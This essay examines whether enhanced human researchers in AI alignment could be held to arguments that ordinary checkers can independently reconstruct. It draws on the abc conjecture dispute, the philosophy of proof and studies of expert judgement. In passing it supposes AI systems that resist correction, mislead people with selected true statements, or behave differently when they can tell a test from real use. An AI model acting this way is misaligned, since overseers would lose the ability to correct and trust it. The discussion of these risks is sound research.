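# Requiring enhanced researchers to give arguments others can reconstruct, and the risk that abler arguers persuade instead

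## Why enhanced researchers would be asked for arguments others can follow

AI alignment is the problem of building AI systems that reliably pursue the aims people intend for them, even after the systems become more capable than those people. Engineers train a modern AI on vast amounts of data and then on rewards for good behaviour, rather than writing its aims into it line by line, and they can only partly interpret its inner workings. When today's models misbehave, developers can usually look for the fault and train again. They may not get a second try with superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best human minds at almost everything, because such a system could stop anyone from correcting it.

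On the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, under the heading *Why would making humans smarter help?*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares describe alignment as probably solvable but far out of reach of the people now working on it. They favour making some people smarter until it comes within reach. They think handing the problem to AI would fail because an AI smart enough to solve it would already be dangerous, and because nobody could check whether its solution was safe. But if people today cannot check an alignment proposal from an AI, it is not obvious how they would check one from a much smarter human. Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish the two cases by motive, since they think humans come "pre-aligned", with the same basic social feelings as everyone else.

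Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works on human intelligence amplification and posts online as tsvibt, has explained the plan in the most detail. In *HIA and X-risk part 1* he credits Yudkowsky with the hope that very smart people might solve alignment. He adds his own argument that most technology improves by trial and error, but a superintelligence has to be aligned on the first try, so researchers can't learn from failed attempts and must understand the system in advance. That takes ideas nobody has had yet, and he thinks more brainpower is the way to get them.

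Benson-Tilsen's *HIA and X-risk part 2* (2026) takes "strong" amplification to mean a gain of something like 30 or 50 IQ points, enough to turn an average person into a genius or a genius into a world-class one. His earlier *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024) set a higher goal of many people seven standard deviations above the mean in cognitive ability. With the usual standard deviation of 15 points, that is an IQ of 205, which about one person in a trillion would have, so we should expect nobody among the world's eight billion people to have it. A 50-point gain would bring someone with an IQ of 155 to that level. Yudkowsky and Soares give no number, but speak of people one or two steps beyond Einstein or John von Neumann.

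An enhanced researcher is a hypothetical person whose reasoning ability has been raised, by genetic or other means, well above that of today's best researchers.

### What the technology can do in late 2026

Parents can already buy a service that is related to cognitive enhancement but weaker. Nucleus Genomics, an American company, analyses embryos from fertility treatment and offers predictions of intelligence, height and disease risk, as CBS News reported in *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing*. According to Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* (2026), the company's model puts the top-scoring embryo of ten about 7.2 IQ points above an average one. The 14.3 points also cited in the coverage are the gap between the top and bottom embryos. Nucleus tested the model on roughly 40,000 siblings in the UK Biobank, a large health database, and not on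 any children born after such a selection. In September the advertising industry's self-regulator concluded that the company had not shown it could identify the embryo that would have the highest IQ as an adult, a finding Nucleus is appealing.

Gene editing is further from clinical use and is not aimed at making people cleverer. Scientific American's *Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology's future uses* covers American scientists who edited embryos they never meant for pregnancy. Origin Genomics, a New York startup, wants to show that repairing disease genes in embryos is worth the risk, as Stein (2026) reported in *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe*.

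Benson-Tilsen's preferred route would go well beyond choosing among ten embryos. Laboratories would build a cell whose genome carries a great many variants that correlate with high IQ, and grow a child from it. Existing genetic scores explain a little over 12 per cent of the variation in IQ, which means they have a correlation with IQ of about a third. Raising the score by ten standard deviations should therefore raise IQ by a bit more than three standard deviations, or about 50 points. The main obstacle he names is that nobody knows how to give such a cell the epigenetic markings, chemical tags on its DNA, that healthy development needs. Even if that were solved, the child would still need years to grow up. He puts the ceiling for editing the brains of living adults at two or three standard deviations, and calls that optimistic.

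### Why not simply trust them

Even if every enhanced researcher is honest, they could still be wrong, and Yudkowsky and Soares give the best reason to worry about it. In their example, generations of able alchemists could not tell whether they knew how to turn lead into gold or only felt close to it. Yudkowsky and Soares think alignment researchers are in that position now. Enhancement is supposed to get them out of it by producing people who catch themselves rationalising and who succeed whenever they expect to. That may happen, but nobody has met such a person yet, and others would have to decide whether enhancement had worked before relying on anything an enhanced researcher said.

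Benson-Tilsen has collected reasons to doubt it while looking for ways enhancement could backfire. He favours enhancement, and warns that he thinks many of the items on his list are false or badly weighted, though some give him pause. People who are always the cleverest in the room might fall in love with their own abilities and stop taking correction. An early cohort might form a tight community, make the same mistakes and check one another less. Geneticists can raise only what they can measure, which in practice means IQ. But he thinks alignment depends unusually heavily on traits that track IQ less closely: patience, humility and the habit of looking for holes in one's own ideas. Enhancement could therefore make someone much better at constructing arguments but hardly better at doubting them.

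Enhancement could also change a researcher's values, and the danger varies a good deal with the method. Benson-Tilsen rates it highest for brain emulation, the simulation of a scanned brain on a computer, because the structures beneath the cortex that carry much of a person's motivation are varied and hard to model, and engineers would fill the gaps with whatever seemed to work. *Aligning Superintelligent Humans*, a LessWrong post about people whose minds run partly on implanted hardware, is more hopeful because better self-understanding should help such people keep their values steady. But it acknowledges that someone could, for example, lose empathy for outsiders while remaining fully capable. It suggests picking candidates with long records of helping others, interviewing their friends and relatives, and enhancing a group so that no single person's oddities prevail, though it concedes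 that one is "still trusting someone to be Good".

The advice to use groups conflicts with Benson-Tilsen's fear of cohorts, though both could be right. A group cancels out its members' individual quirks but strengthens the ones they share. People who went through the same procedure, grew up knowing they were exceptional and mostly talk to each other would probably share many quirks.

Societies have long practice at noticing when people within the ordinary human range are mistaken, bluffing or lying. Benson-Tilsen worries that enhanced people fall outside that range, so society becomes worse at understanding what they are doing and at telling when they are deceiving others or overconfident. He adds that they might be especially good at wrongly persuading society to let them build general AI, which would be a public error caused by the same talent that made the plan attractive.

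### The case that modest enhancement is safe

Yudkowsky and Soares think most of this is manageable. Augmented humans would keep essentially the same brain architecture and emotions as everyone else, so they think the differences in motive and comprehensibility that make AI so frightening to them are unlikely to arise between ordinary people and modestly smarter ones. The researchers would only need to become clever enough to work out how to build a superintelligence deliberately, so no one would have to stay sane while growing into a mind millions of times larger. The remaining problem is the ordinary one of getting people to act in the interest of those they work for, but with higher stakes. They grant that a fear of power grabs is reasonable.

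Their optimism depends on several conditions. The people should be visibly altruistic to begin with, their intelligence should rise slowly, and they should work inside a well-designed institution with sound incentives. The race to build superintelligence must also stop first, because the plan needs many enhanced researchers with years or decades to work.

The condition about altruism is the weakest. Benson-Tilsen assumes that enhancement would be open to anyone, because he thinks restricting it to the morally deserving is unworkable and ethically fraught. On the genetic route, which he thinks is the most likely, the candidate is an embryo with no record of altruism. An institution could still select for altruism later, when it hires adults, but the selectors would then be assessing someone cleverer than themselves. It is also debatable whether seven standard deviations counts as modest.

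Still, the argument supports trusting enhanced researchers' motives, and it seems fair to say that a person with a human brain and a human childhood is more likely to mean well than an AI trained from scratch. The argument gives much less reason to expect that they will avoid honest mistakes. A kind, sincere, well-supervised researcher with a subtly wrong theory of alignment would meet every one of those conditions.

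### Where checking the argument matters most

Whether honest error is dangerous depends on what other people can do to catch it. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, sorts research by how people evaluate it. He is writing about research by AI systems, and he mentions enhanced human labour as another option if neither ordinary people nor AI at the level of top experts proves good enough. But his categories don't depend on who produced the work, so they largely apply to enhanced researchers too.

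Some research can be judged by a score. Carlsmith calls this "number go up", and a typical case is training a model to predict internet text more accurately. If an enhanced researcher proposes a better training method, others can run it and check the score. They may have to make sure that nobody has gamed the measure, but they don't need to follow the reasoning behind the method.

A larger part of research is what Carlsmith calls normal science. Its questions are vaguer, such as whether an experiment was well run or an interpretation fits the data, but experts in physics or biology tend to converge on answers because experimental results keep exposing mistakes. He also includes mathematics, since people are good at checking proofs. A baffling idea from an enhanced biologist would still have to make predictions, and ordinary biologists could test them.

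Conceptual research has neither support. People think about a question, argue over it and come to a view, but they don't find out in time whether they were right. Examples include philosophy, forecasting the distant future and some political debate. Carlsmith considers the human record in this kind of research much weaker, with long-lasting disagreements.

Some alignment research is conceptual in this sense. Carlsmith's examples include describing how a future system might go wrong, critiquing safety methods that nobody can yet try out, and working out what it means for something to be an agent. He also includes safety cases, which are structured arguments that a given system will not cause a catastrophe. Even when the evidence in a safety case comes from experiments, somebody has to combine it into an overall judgment. The boundary between conceptual and empirical work can shift. For example,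 researchers once discussed deceptive AI only in theory and can now study some versions of it in the laboratory. Carlsmith reports meeting people who think conceptual work is nearly all that matters for alignment and others who think it is irrelevant. He assumes that a safe path to superintelligence needs a good deal of it.

Yudkowsky and Soares use Einstein as their model of what enhancement should produce, a man who reached general relativity from faint hints in the evidence. Carlsmith points out that relativity, though conceptually bold, does not count as conceptual research in his sense, because other physicists could test its predictions and check its mathematics. An enhanced alignment researcher might reason as well as Einstein but have no such test to offer. Colleagues would have only the argument and the author's reputation to go on, and for the reasons above, an enhanced person's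 reputation is hard to interpret.

### The requirement and two predictions about it

In a short story Ted Chiang published in *Nature* in 2000, human scientists have little left to do but interpret the work of "metahumans". Under the proposed safeguard, unenhanced people would not only interpret such work but also still decide whether to rely on it.

The safeguard, a legibility requirement, is that nobody may rely on an enhanced researcher's conclusion unless unenhanced checkers can independently reconstruct the argument for it. Unenhanced checkers are people of present-day ability, expert or not, who decide whether to accept the argument. They reconstruct it independently when they rebuild it from its premises without relying on the author's word, wording or guidance.

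The rule restricts only which conclusions people may rely on. Enhanced researchers may still publish what they like and follow hunches they cannot put into words. Even when others can reconstruct an argument, nobody has to act on its conclusion, which might fail some other test. True conclusions will sometimes go unused because nobody could simplify the arguments for them enough for others to follow. That loss might be acceptable under the conditions that Yudkowsky and Soares set, with the AI race halted and decades available, but perhaps not in the middle of a race. The rule also depends on present-day people being able to judge alignment arguments at all, which is disputed.

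In Carlsmith's terms, the rule has readers rely less on judging the process behind a piece of work and more on judging the work itself. A reader can assess a string theory textbook by working through its claims, or by looking into the professors who wrote it and the peer review it went through, but people usually do both at once without noticing. Carlsmith imagines a detective who believes Bob's alibi because it is detailed and consistent. The detail persuades only because the detective assumes that Bob could not invent so much and keep it straight, which a superintelligent Bob could do. An enhanced researcher is not superintelligent, but coherence might still be somewhat weaker evidence from someone who produces it easily than from an ordinary colleague.

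The hopeful prediction is that the requirement replaces private judgement with reasoning that others can check. A wrong conclusion needs a false premise or a bad step somewhere. Because the author has to show every step, checkers who rebuild the argument for themselves will find the fault, even if they could never have devised the argument. The opposing prediction is that the abler party, who chooses the premises, the framing and the size of each step, can lead a checker through an argument in which nothing looks wrong. The checker comes away with a sense of understanding, which can arise whether or not they have understood.

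The predictions differ over the rate of false acceptance, meaning the share of arguments with wrong conclusions that checkers accept, which someone could in principle measure. The hopeful prediction is that, when arguer and checker have the same information, this rate stays low as the ability gap (the difference in their reasoning ability) grows, while the other is that it rises. The rate could rise even if nobody lies, because a researcher who has fooled himself into a wrong conclusion will argue for it just as skillfully.

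## What counts as independently reconstructing an argument

To "independently reconstruct" an argument could mean as little as reading it without objecting, or as much as working it out again from a blank page. The legibility requirement protects people much better under some readings than under others. Five possible demands cover most of the range, from least to most strict: a checker might have to follow the steps, restate them, answer questions about them, re-derive the conclusion from the premises alone, or find where the argument would fail if a premise changed.

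We can try all of them on a short, old proof that √2 is irrational, meaning that no fraction of whole numbers equals it. Suppose some fraction did, and write it in lowest terms as p/q. Squaring gives p² = 2q², so p² is even. Odd numbers have odd squares, so p must be even too, and we can write it as 2r. Then 4r² = 2q², which means q² = 2r², so q is even by the same reasoning. But p and q can't both be even if the fraction is in lowest terms, so there is no such fraction.

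### From following to finding the breaking point

Following the proof that √2 is irrational means agreeing with each line as it comes. That standard excludes people who can't read algebra and people who accept the result because the author is famous, but few others. If we replace 2 with 4, the lines read almost as smoothly. We get p² = 4q², so p² is a multiple of 4, so p is a multiple of 4, and so on until we have "proved" that √4, which is 2, is irrational. The mistake is the step from p² to p, since 36 is a multiple of 4 but 6 isn't. A fast reader can easily miss such a mistake, especially when the conclusion isn't obviously absurd.

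To restate the proof, a checker has to remember its outline: take a fraction in lowest terms, show that the top and bottom are both even, and notice the contradiction. People who stopped following halfway will fail. But a student can recite all this from memory in an exam without knowing why the fraction has to be in lowest terms.

Questions can show whether someone has reconstructed an argument or only memorized it. For the proof that √2 is irrational, someone could ask why the fraction p/q has to be in lowest terms, or why p can't be odd. Elizabeth Van Nostrand, who blogs about checking the claims in nonfiction books, describes a familiar sign of trouble: you feel you understand an argument, excitedly tell your friends, and then can't answer their obvious questions. But a lot depends on who asks. If the author suggests the questions, they will tend to concern the parts the author has thought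 about, and an honestly mistaken author hasn't thought hard enough about the part that is wrong.

For a re-derivation, the checker puts the page away and has to prove the result again using only the definition of a fraction and ordinary arithmetic. Now the checker must supply the reason for the step from p² to p. The new proof may take a different route. For example, 2 divides p² an even number of times and 2q² an odd number of times, so the two can't be equal. A checker who finds that route has good grounds for the conclusion even if the original proof had a gap. Re-derivation can still fail as a check when the checker has memorised the proof or makes the same mistake as its author.

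The last demand is to change a premise and say where the argument breaks. The proof that √2 is irrational still works with 3 in place of 2. With 4, it breaks at the step from "p² is a multiple of 4" to "p is a multiple of 4", and a checker who can point there knows what the proof depends on. With 8, it breaks at the same step, since 4² is a multiple of 8 and 4 isn't, even though the conclusion that √8 is irrational is true.

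To reconstruct an argument independently, a checker must re-derive it without relying on the author. It makes sense to also ask the checker what would make the argument fail, because this takes little extra time and is hard to answer from memory. Suppose an enhanced researcher argues that a certain training method produces honest AI systems. A checker should be able to say which step no longer holds if the systems can tell a test from real use. If no change to the premises seems to affect the conclusion, either the checker hasn't understood the argument or the conclusion never depended on the premises.

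This standard is stricter than normal practice in mathematics, where few people could re-derive most of the theorems they use. Mathematicians can be less strict because they read work by colleagues of roughly their own ability, and because many others will use the same theorem and may find its faults.

### Taking the author's word without noticing

Mathematicians accept proofs that skip steps, run to great length or depend on a computer, but they generally refuse arguments that show a result to be overwhelmingly probable. The philosopher Don Fallis argued that they have no good grounds for this distinction. *Probabilistic Proofs and Transferability* (Easwaran, 2009) defends the mathematicians. On Easwaran's account, an acceptable proof is transferable, meaning that a typical expert can become convinced using only the proof and what they already know, without taking the author's word for anything.

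*Proofs, Reliable Processes, and Justification in Mathematics* (2020) explains the standard example of a probabilistic proof, the Miller–Rabin test for prime numbers. To test a large number n, a computer picks k numbers at random and checks whether any of them is a "witness", a number that proves n is not prime. If it finds none, it classifies n as prime, and the chance that this is wrong is below 1 in 4ᵏ. With twenty picks, that is less than one in a trillion.

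If the author now publishes the twenty numbers, readers can confirm that none of them is a witness. But the one-in-a-trillion figure holds only if the author picked them at random, and readers have to trust the author on that. Someone who wanted n to look prime could have searched for twenty numbers that aren't witnesses.

Jackson (2009), in *Randomized Arguments are Transferable*, replied that these arguments are also transferable on any suitable definition, and a doubtful reader can pick twenty fresh numbers. Fallis, in *Probabilistic proofs and the collective epistemic goals of mathematicians*, agreed that mathematicians' collective goals matter, but denied that transferability explains why they completely reject probabilistic proofs.

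The same hidden trust could easily turn up in alignment research, whoever is right about primes. An enhanced researcher might write that she considered forty objections to a safety plan and answered each. Checkers could confirm all forty answers and still be trusting her that these were the objections that mattered. They can't draw a fresh sample, as they could with primes, because they would have to think of objections as searching as hers.

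The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko raised a related worry in 1979 about the four-colour theorem, the result that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no neighbouring regions match. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken had proved it three years earlier by reducing it to well over a thousand cases, which a computer then worked through. Tymoczko thought that a proof should be surveyable, so that a person can look it over and check it from beginning to end, and nobody could do that here. (Proof-checking software has since confirmed the theorem, but no person has surveyed all the cases.)

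Tymoczko also imagined a Martian genius called Simon, who starts leaving out proofs, saying that they are too long to print and that he has verified them himself. Other Martians can reconstruct some of his results but not others, yet his prestige is so great that they accept them all, under the heading "Simon says". Simon is more or less an enhanced researcher who isn't required to give arguments others can reconstruct. Tymoczko thought relying on a computer had the same logical form, except that people have good independent grounds for thinking computers reliable.

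Even people who can check an argument may check it badly. De Toffoli (2021), in *Groundwork for a Fallibilist Account of Mathematics*, starts from the fact that careful and competent mathematicians sometimes go wrong. She calls an argument a "simil-proof" if mathematicians can share and check it, some of them have checked and accepted it, and it broadly meets their community's standards, whether or not it is really a proof. She thinks a simil-proof can justify belief even if a flaw turns up later, because justification in mathematics serves mainly to ensure that the community can correct its errors. In *Proofs for a Price* (2024), she adds that nobody can tell a correct proof by its appearance.

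When checkers approve an enhanced researcher's argument, they can be sure only that it is a simil-proof, which may still contain a flaw. That is usually good enough in mathematics, where a flaw can go unnoticed for ten years without doing much harm, but a flaw in an argument for launching a superintelligence may do harm before anyone finds it. The requirement therefore has to expose errors before anyone relies on the conclusion. This is the main reason to make checkers rebuild an argument, even though reading it would take much less work.

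### What authors can do to help

Van Nostrand uses "epistemic legibility" for the traits that make a work easy to check. (Machine-learning researchers give "legibility" a narrower, measurable meaning.) Readers of a legible work can tell which claims the conclusion depends on and how to test them. They need little outside context, and they can accept one part while rejecting another. A legible work may still be wrong. In her example, someone gives an exact figure for England's GDP in 1700 and names the tax records and method behind it. The figure is probably wrong, since she typed it at random, but a critic could show why. The statement that England was historically rich gives a critic nothing specific to check.

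She had a less comfortable experience with James C. Scott's *Against the Grain*, a history of the earliest states. On first reading, she expected it to be the easiest book she had ever checked, because Scott carefully labelled his sources, claims and inferences. When she finally looked up his date for the first walled territorial state, she realised that he hadn't defined "state" in the preface, the introduction or the first three chapters. His eventual definition differed from the one she found elsewhere. This is one reader and one book, but even a practised checker reading a cooperative author felt she understood the book until she tried to test a single claim.

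Authors can also fake legibility. Van Nostrand describes advertisements for alternative medicine that open with precise, well-cited numbers about neurons and then move on to vague promises about a pill. She also notices that people argue with clear writers, because it is easy, and walk away from obscure ones, which rewards obscurity. The legibility requirement would partly correct this, because an obscure researcher's conclusions would go unused.

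### Who checks, for how long, and with what help

Applying the requirement means deciding how many people must reconstruct an argument and who they should be. One checker is too few, because that person may have the same blind spot as the author. A whole field provides only three checkers if most of its members defer to the three who read the paper. It would be better for several experts to rebuild the argument separately and then compare notes. They need to be experts because even the proof about √2 takes some algebra. Everyone else would still rely on the experts' word, much as people do now, but the experts would not be relying on the enhanced researcher's word.

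It is probably best to set a generous time limit for reconstruction in advance and, if nobody succeeds by then, to treat the conclusion as unusable for now but not as refuted. Without a limit, an author can respond to every failed attempt by asking for another year, so no argument ever fails the test. The limit should be generous because sound but difficult arguments would fail under a tight one.

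Whether to allow coaching is harder to settle. Experts learn a lot by talking to each other, and a ban would cause many good arguments to fail. But a much abler coach can steer people past a weak step, perhaps without knowing that it is weak. For Van Nostrand, one mark of a legible explanation is that it works for many readers without tailoring, which is a useful test here. Authors could answer questions in writing where everyone can see the answers, and people who have seen only the written record could do the final reconstruction. If the only people who can rebuild an argument are those who spent months with its author, it is hard to know whether they gained insight or were just persuaded.

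Premises need checking too, because a checker can reason correctly from a false premise. Authors needn't defend every premise. Van Nostrand, for example, approves of a historian of Sparta who assumes that slavery is wrong, since his readers agree. But the checkers should either accept a premise already or be able to test it themselves. Otherwise, they should approve only the claim that the plan is safe if the premise holds. That will often be disappointing, because an enhanced researcher's most important premise may be a judgement that she can't fully put into words.

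### The abc dispute

Shinichi Mochizuki, a mathematician at Kyoto University, is not enhanced, but his claimed proof of the abc conjecture is probably the best real example of an argument that able people have tried and failed to reconstruct. The conjecture concerns whole numbers with no common factor where a + b = c. If d is the product of the different primes that divide a, b or c, then d is usually larger than c. For 4 + 9 = 13, d is 2 × 3 × 13, or 78. But for 3 + 125 = 128, d is only 2 × 3 × 5, or 30. The conjecture is that such exceptions are rare, in the sense that for any ε greater than zero, only finitely many triples have c larger than d^(1+ε).

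Mochizuki announced his proof in August 2012. Three months later, the mathematician Cathy O'Neil objected in *The ABC Conjecture has not been proved* (2012) that an argument is a proof only if it can readily convince other mathematicians, and that convincing them is the author's job. Her standard is close to a legibility requirement for mathematics.

In March 2018 two leading number theorists, Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix, spent a week in Kyoto discussing the argument with Mochizuki and his colleague Yuichiro Hoshi. Scholze and Stix concluded in *Why abc is still a conjecture* (2018) that there was no proof. They located the problem in Corollary 3.12 of Mochizuki's third paper, an inequality on which the rest of the argument depends.

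A simplified version shows why the disagreement matters. Let h measure, roughly, how large the numbers in the triple are, and let D reflect the primes involved. Proving the conjecture requires an upper limit on h in terms of D. Leaving out error terms, Mochizuki's inequality is that −h is at most the average of jD − j²h, as j runs from 1 up to some whole number. If j stops at 2, the average is 1.5D − 2.5h, and the inequality rearranges to the limit h ≤ D. Scholze and Stix argued that his reasoning supports only a version without the factor j², in which each term is jD − h and −h is therefore at most 1.5D − h. Then h cancels, leaving 0 ≤ D, which puts no limit on h.

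Scholze and Stix reached this conclusion by simplifying Mochizuki's inter-universal Teichmüller theory (IUT). The theory uses many labelled copies of the same mathematical objects and links them in ways that deliberately discard some of their structure. The two treated the copies as a single object. They admitted that others might accuse them of removing the interesting mathematics, but held that the simplifications did not affect their point and that Mochizuki had not convinced them otherwise.

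Mochizuki called that "completely false" in a reply quoted in the blog post *easy as abc* (2022). In *Comments on the Manuscript by Scholze-Stix* (2018), he also complained that Scholze and Stix had raised vague doubts without rigorous proofs. His longer *Report on Discussions* (2019) illustrates the disagreement with a toy example in which A and B are positive numbers, A = 2B, and someone proves that −2B ≤ −2A + 1. Substituting A for 2B gives −A ≤ −2A + 1, so A is at most 1, which corresponds to the ceiling. According to Mochizuki, his critics in effect set A equal to B. Since A = 2B, both numbers would then be zero, contradicting the assumption that they are positive. He writes that anyone can produce a contradiction by treating things that an argument keeps distinct as the same.

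The toy argument is valid, and Mochizuki is right about merging. But the two sides had in effect changed a premise to see where the argument broke, and they disagreed about the result. Scholze and Stix removed the labels and found no step that needed them. Mochizuki maintains that the main results fail without them. Outsiders need a written step that works with the labels and fails without them, in enough detail to check.

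Time and coaching also matter a good deal here. Mochizuki holds that a week is never enough and that real progress takes months of discussion. In *On the Formalization of IUT* (2026), he describes a vicious circle in which people won't study the papers seriously until they are confident the theory is correct, and can't gain that confidence without studying them. He adds that many others have studied them in detail. If the rule put no limits on time or coaching, his supporters could say that people have already reconstructed the proof. His own institute's journal accepted it in 2020, as Peter Woit, who blogs on mathematics and physics from Columbia University, recounts in *Latest on abc*, but Scholze had not changed his mind. Mochizuki is the journal's chief editor, though he did not handle the paper. In *Final Report on the Mochizuki-Scholze-Stix Controversy* (2025), Joshi argues that the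 published proof is incomplete, that the critics also made mistakes, and that his own work supplies a sound version of the theory.

The most thorough outside attempt so far is Project LANA, a group based at ZEN University in Japan that wants to put the theory into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The group began work in autumn 2023 and gave an interim report in July 2026. According to ZEN University's announcement of the report, many members still can't see how Corollary 3.12 follows from the theorem before it. In particular, the papers don't clearly explain why two calculations that Mochizuki treats as equivalent are equivalent. The group has suspended judgement because it can't tell whether the gap is in the proof or in its own understanding.

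Woit, in *Various and Sundry* (2026), thinks LANA found a precise gap where Scholze and Stix had said there was a problem. A reader replied below his post with passages from the LANA report that complicate this view. The group agrees that the comparison Scholze and Stix examined would ruin the proof, but thinks Mochizuki's argument avoids it and depends on a different compatibility condition, which is "not manifestly false" but which LANA can't prove. Mochizuki says his group's Lean code already records the logic of the final step, but is still skeletal and not ready for release.

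Under a legibility requirement, nobody could rely on Mochizuki's proof in late 2026. That seems the right result even if he turns out to be correct, because the people he needs to convince have had fourteen years and still can't write the step down.

### What a failed reconstruction shows

Checkers may fail to rebuild an argument because it is wrong, because its author explained it badly, or because they aren't able enough. Some failures are also stronger evidence of error than others. Scholze and Stix said what they thought went wrong and what followed from it, which gave Mochizuki something definite to answer. LANA reports a step it can't complete, which is weaker evidence.

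The wider the ability gap between author and checkers, the less a failed reconstruction counts against the argument. Suppose, for illustration, that an argument is as likely to be sound as not, and that checkers fail to reconstruct 90 per cent of unsound arguments. If they can reconstruct 90 per cent of sound ones, a failure lowers the chance that this argument is sound from 50 per cent to 10 per cent. If the author is so far ahead that they can reconstruct only 20 per cent of sound ones, a failure lowers it only to about 47 per cent. Checkers who can't reconstruct an enhanced researcher's argument should therefore usually say that they can't rely on it, and be slow to say that it is mistaken.

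Failure to reconstruct an argument shows even less about its conclusion, as the √8 example showed on a small scale. On 7 December 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and a colleague, working closely with the company's AI model Claude, had proved the abc conjecture and several other famous problems. As Raw Story's *The world will never be the same* (2026) reported, he has so far released only the statements in Lean, with placeholders for the proofs, so there is nothing to reconstruct yet. The proofs will probably follow, since he unveiled one of the Riemann hypothesis less than three weeks earlier and the teams behind Lean certified it the next day. If they do, Mochizuki will have been right about the conjecture, but his own argument will still be missing the same step.

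## How much research taste can be put into checkable reasons

An experienced researcher may dismiss an idea within seconds and then need a week to explain why. Research taste is this kind of skilled judgement about which questions, ideas and results are promising or sound, and researchers can't fully put it into words. If alignment needs new ideas, as Benson-Tilsen believes, taste may be the most valuable thing an enhanced researcher can offer. But under the legibility requirement, her taste doesn't count as support for a conclusion unless she can turn it into reasons that others can check.

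### Where taste enters research

Researchers use taste to choose questions. An enhanced researcher might suspect that alignment depends on how a mind's goals change as it learns new concepts, and spend five years studying this. The requirement to give arguments others can reconstruct doesn't stop her, and if her hunch is wrong, she loses five years but harms nobody.

Taste also guides the choice of approach, where a mistake can do more damage. In *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, Africa (2026) thinks most of his team's research programmes are stuck at formalization, which means turning a vague worry into a precise question. For example, people who study a language model's "persona" have to decide whether to treat it as a cluster in the network's internal activity, a hidden factor behind its behaviour, or a state it tends to return to. AI can propose twenty definitions,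 but in Africa's view a person still has to judge which one captures the worry.

Suppose our researcher defines a deceptive model as one that asserts things it internally represents as false, then proves that her training method never produces one. Every step of the proof could be right, and the method could still produce a model that misleads people with carefully chosen true statements. She chose the definition by taste, but the safety argument now depends on it, so checkers have to be able to question it.

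The stakes are highest when someone has to decide whether a safety argument is good enough to act on. A researcher might read a safety case that answers every objection and feel it is solid, or feel that something is missing. If she wrongly feels it is solid, developers may launch a superintelligence that nobody can correct. The requirement to give checkable reasons has to cover this judgement and any earlier choice that has become a premise of the argument, but it need not cover the rest of research taste.

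### What experts notice and how they weigh it

In *Of the Standard of Taste*, the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume retells a story from *Don Quixote* about two men known for judging wine. One tastes from a barrel and calls the wine good, apart from a slight taste of leather. The other also approves, but notices iron. Everyone laughs at them until someone empties the barrel and finds an old key on a leather thong at the bottom. Hume thought general rules of good writing vindicate a critic much as the key vindicated the two men. He added that their palates would have been just as fine if nobody had emptied the barrel, but they would have had more trouble convincing the bystanders.

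The key settled the matter because the men had said something specific and anyone can recognise a key, even without a good palate. But it confirmed only the iron and the leather, not their verdict that the wine was otherwise good. Similarly, if an enhanced researcher says that step nine of an argument assumes the AI can't tell a test from real use, checkers can examine that step. If she says the rest of the argument is fine, they have no comparable way to confirm it.

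Psychologists have studied the difference between noticing and overall verdicts in working experts. *Man Versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) used the judgements of 29 clinical psychologists, who each rated how likely 861 psychiatric patients were to be psychotic rather than neurotic, based on eleven personality-test scores per patient. Many in the field believed that the diagnosis depended on subtle patterns among the scores, which simple addition would miss.

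For each clinician, Goldberg found the weighted sum of the eleven scores that best predicted that clinician's own ratings. He built these equations without using the patients' true diagnoses. He then compared the clinicians and their equations with the diagnoses, and 86 per cent of the equations were more accurate than the clinician they were based on. The typical correlation with the truth was .31 for an equation and .28 for a clinician, where 1 would be perfect and 0 useless. When Goldberg built each equation from a seventh of the cases and tested it on the others, it was still more accurate than the clinician 79 per cent of the time.

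The reason is that people are inconsistent. They get tired or bored, and may rate the same scores differently on different days, while an equation always gives the same answer. Goldberg's mathematics lets us estimate how much accuracy they lose this way. A clinician's accuracy is the accuracy of their equation (.31) multiplied by how closely their ratings follow it (.77 on average), plus whatever valid insight the equation misses. The product is about .24, so the clinicians lost about .07 by departing from their equations. They did know something that a weighted sum couldn't express, but it added back only roughly .05.

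In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), Robyn Dawes asked how much the experts' weights contributed to the equations' success. He and a colleague generated ten thousand equations with random weights, requiring only that each score count in the right direction. On Goldberg's task these averaged .30, almost as good as the equations that imitated clinicians, and equal weights reached .34. In another study, judges who predicted students' grades scored .33, equations that imitated the judges scored .50, and equal weights scored .60. Dawes concluded that experts know what to look for but are bad at adding it up. The psychologist Paul Meehl had argued in 1954 that formulas predict better than clinicians, and 25 years later Dawes could find no study in which clinicians had beaten a formula that used the same coded information.

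In his most striking example, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded particular features of each biopsy, and then rated the overall severity. Their overall ratings had essentially no relation to how long the patients lived, but the features they had recorded did predict survival once a statistician combined them.

Later evidence for the equations is weaker, at least for real experts. *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) pooled 35 studies covering 52 judgement tasks. Replacing people with equations that imitated them raised the correlation by .07 overall, by .12 for novices and by only .03 for experts, and the margin of error for experts included no gain. Kaufmann and Wittmann don't think this difference clearly shows that expertise matters, and when they corrected a subset of the studies for measurement error, the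 overall gain rose to .23.

These studies carry over to alignment only in part. The clinicians judged 861 similar cases using the same eleven scores, and the researchers could look up the right answers afterwards. Nobody will have hundreds of superintelligences with known outcomes to compare. An equation that predicts an enhanced researcher's verdicts also wouldn't count as a reconstruction of her argument, because nobody could learn from it why the verdicts were right. It would also copy any misconceptions she had. Pooling the 29 clinicians worked better than imitating a typical one (.35 against .31), but pooling doesn't remove a misconception they all share.

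The more useful lesson is to ask experts to rate options on specific points, not to argue for a conclusion. Dawes describes a dispute in Denver in 1974, when the police wanted to switch to hollow-point bullets and civil liberties groups objected. Each side had recruited ballistics experts to argue for or against particular bullets. Two researchers instead asked the policymakers what they cared about: how well a bullet stopped an attacker, how badly it injured people and how much it endangered bystanders. The experts then rated each bullet on those points alone. The bullet that scored best with all three weighted equally stopped attackers better than the existing one and was less likely to injure people, and everyone involved accepted it.

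An institution could question an enhanced researcher in the same way. It could ask her which of a plan's assumptions worry her, how likely each is to fail, and what would happen if it did. Checkers could then examine each answer separately and work out the overall risk themselves. This would be better than asking her only whether the plan is safe, because nobody can check a single verdict part by part.

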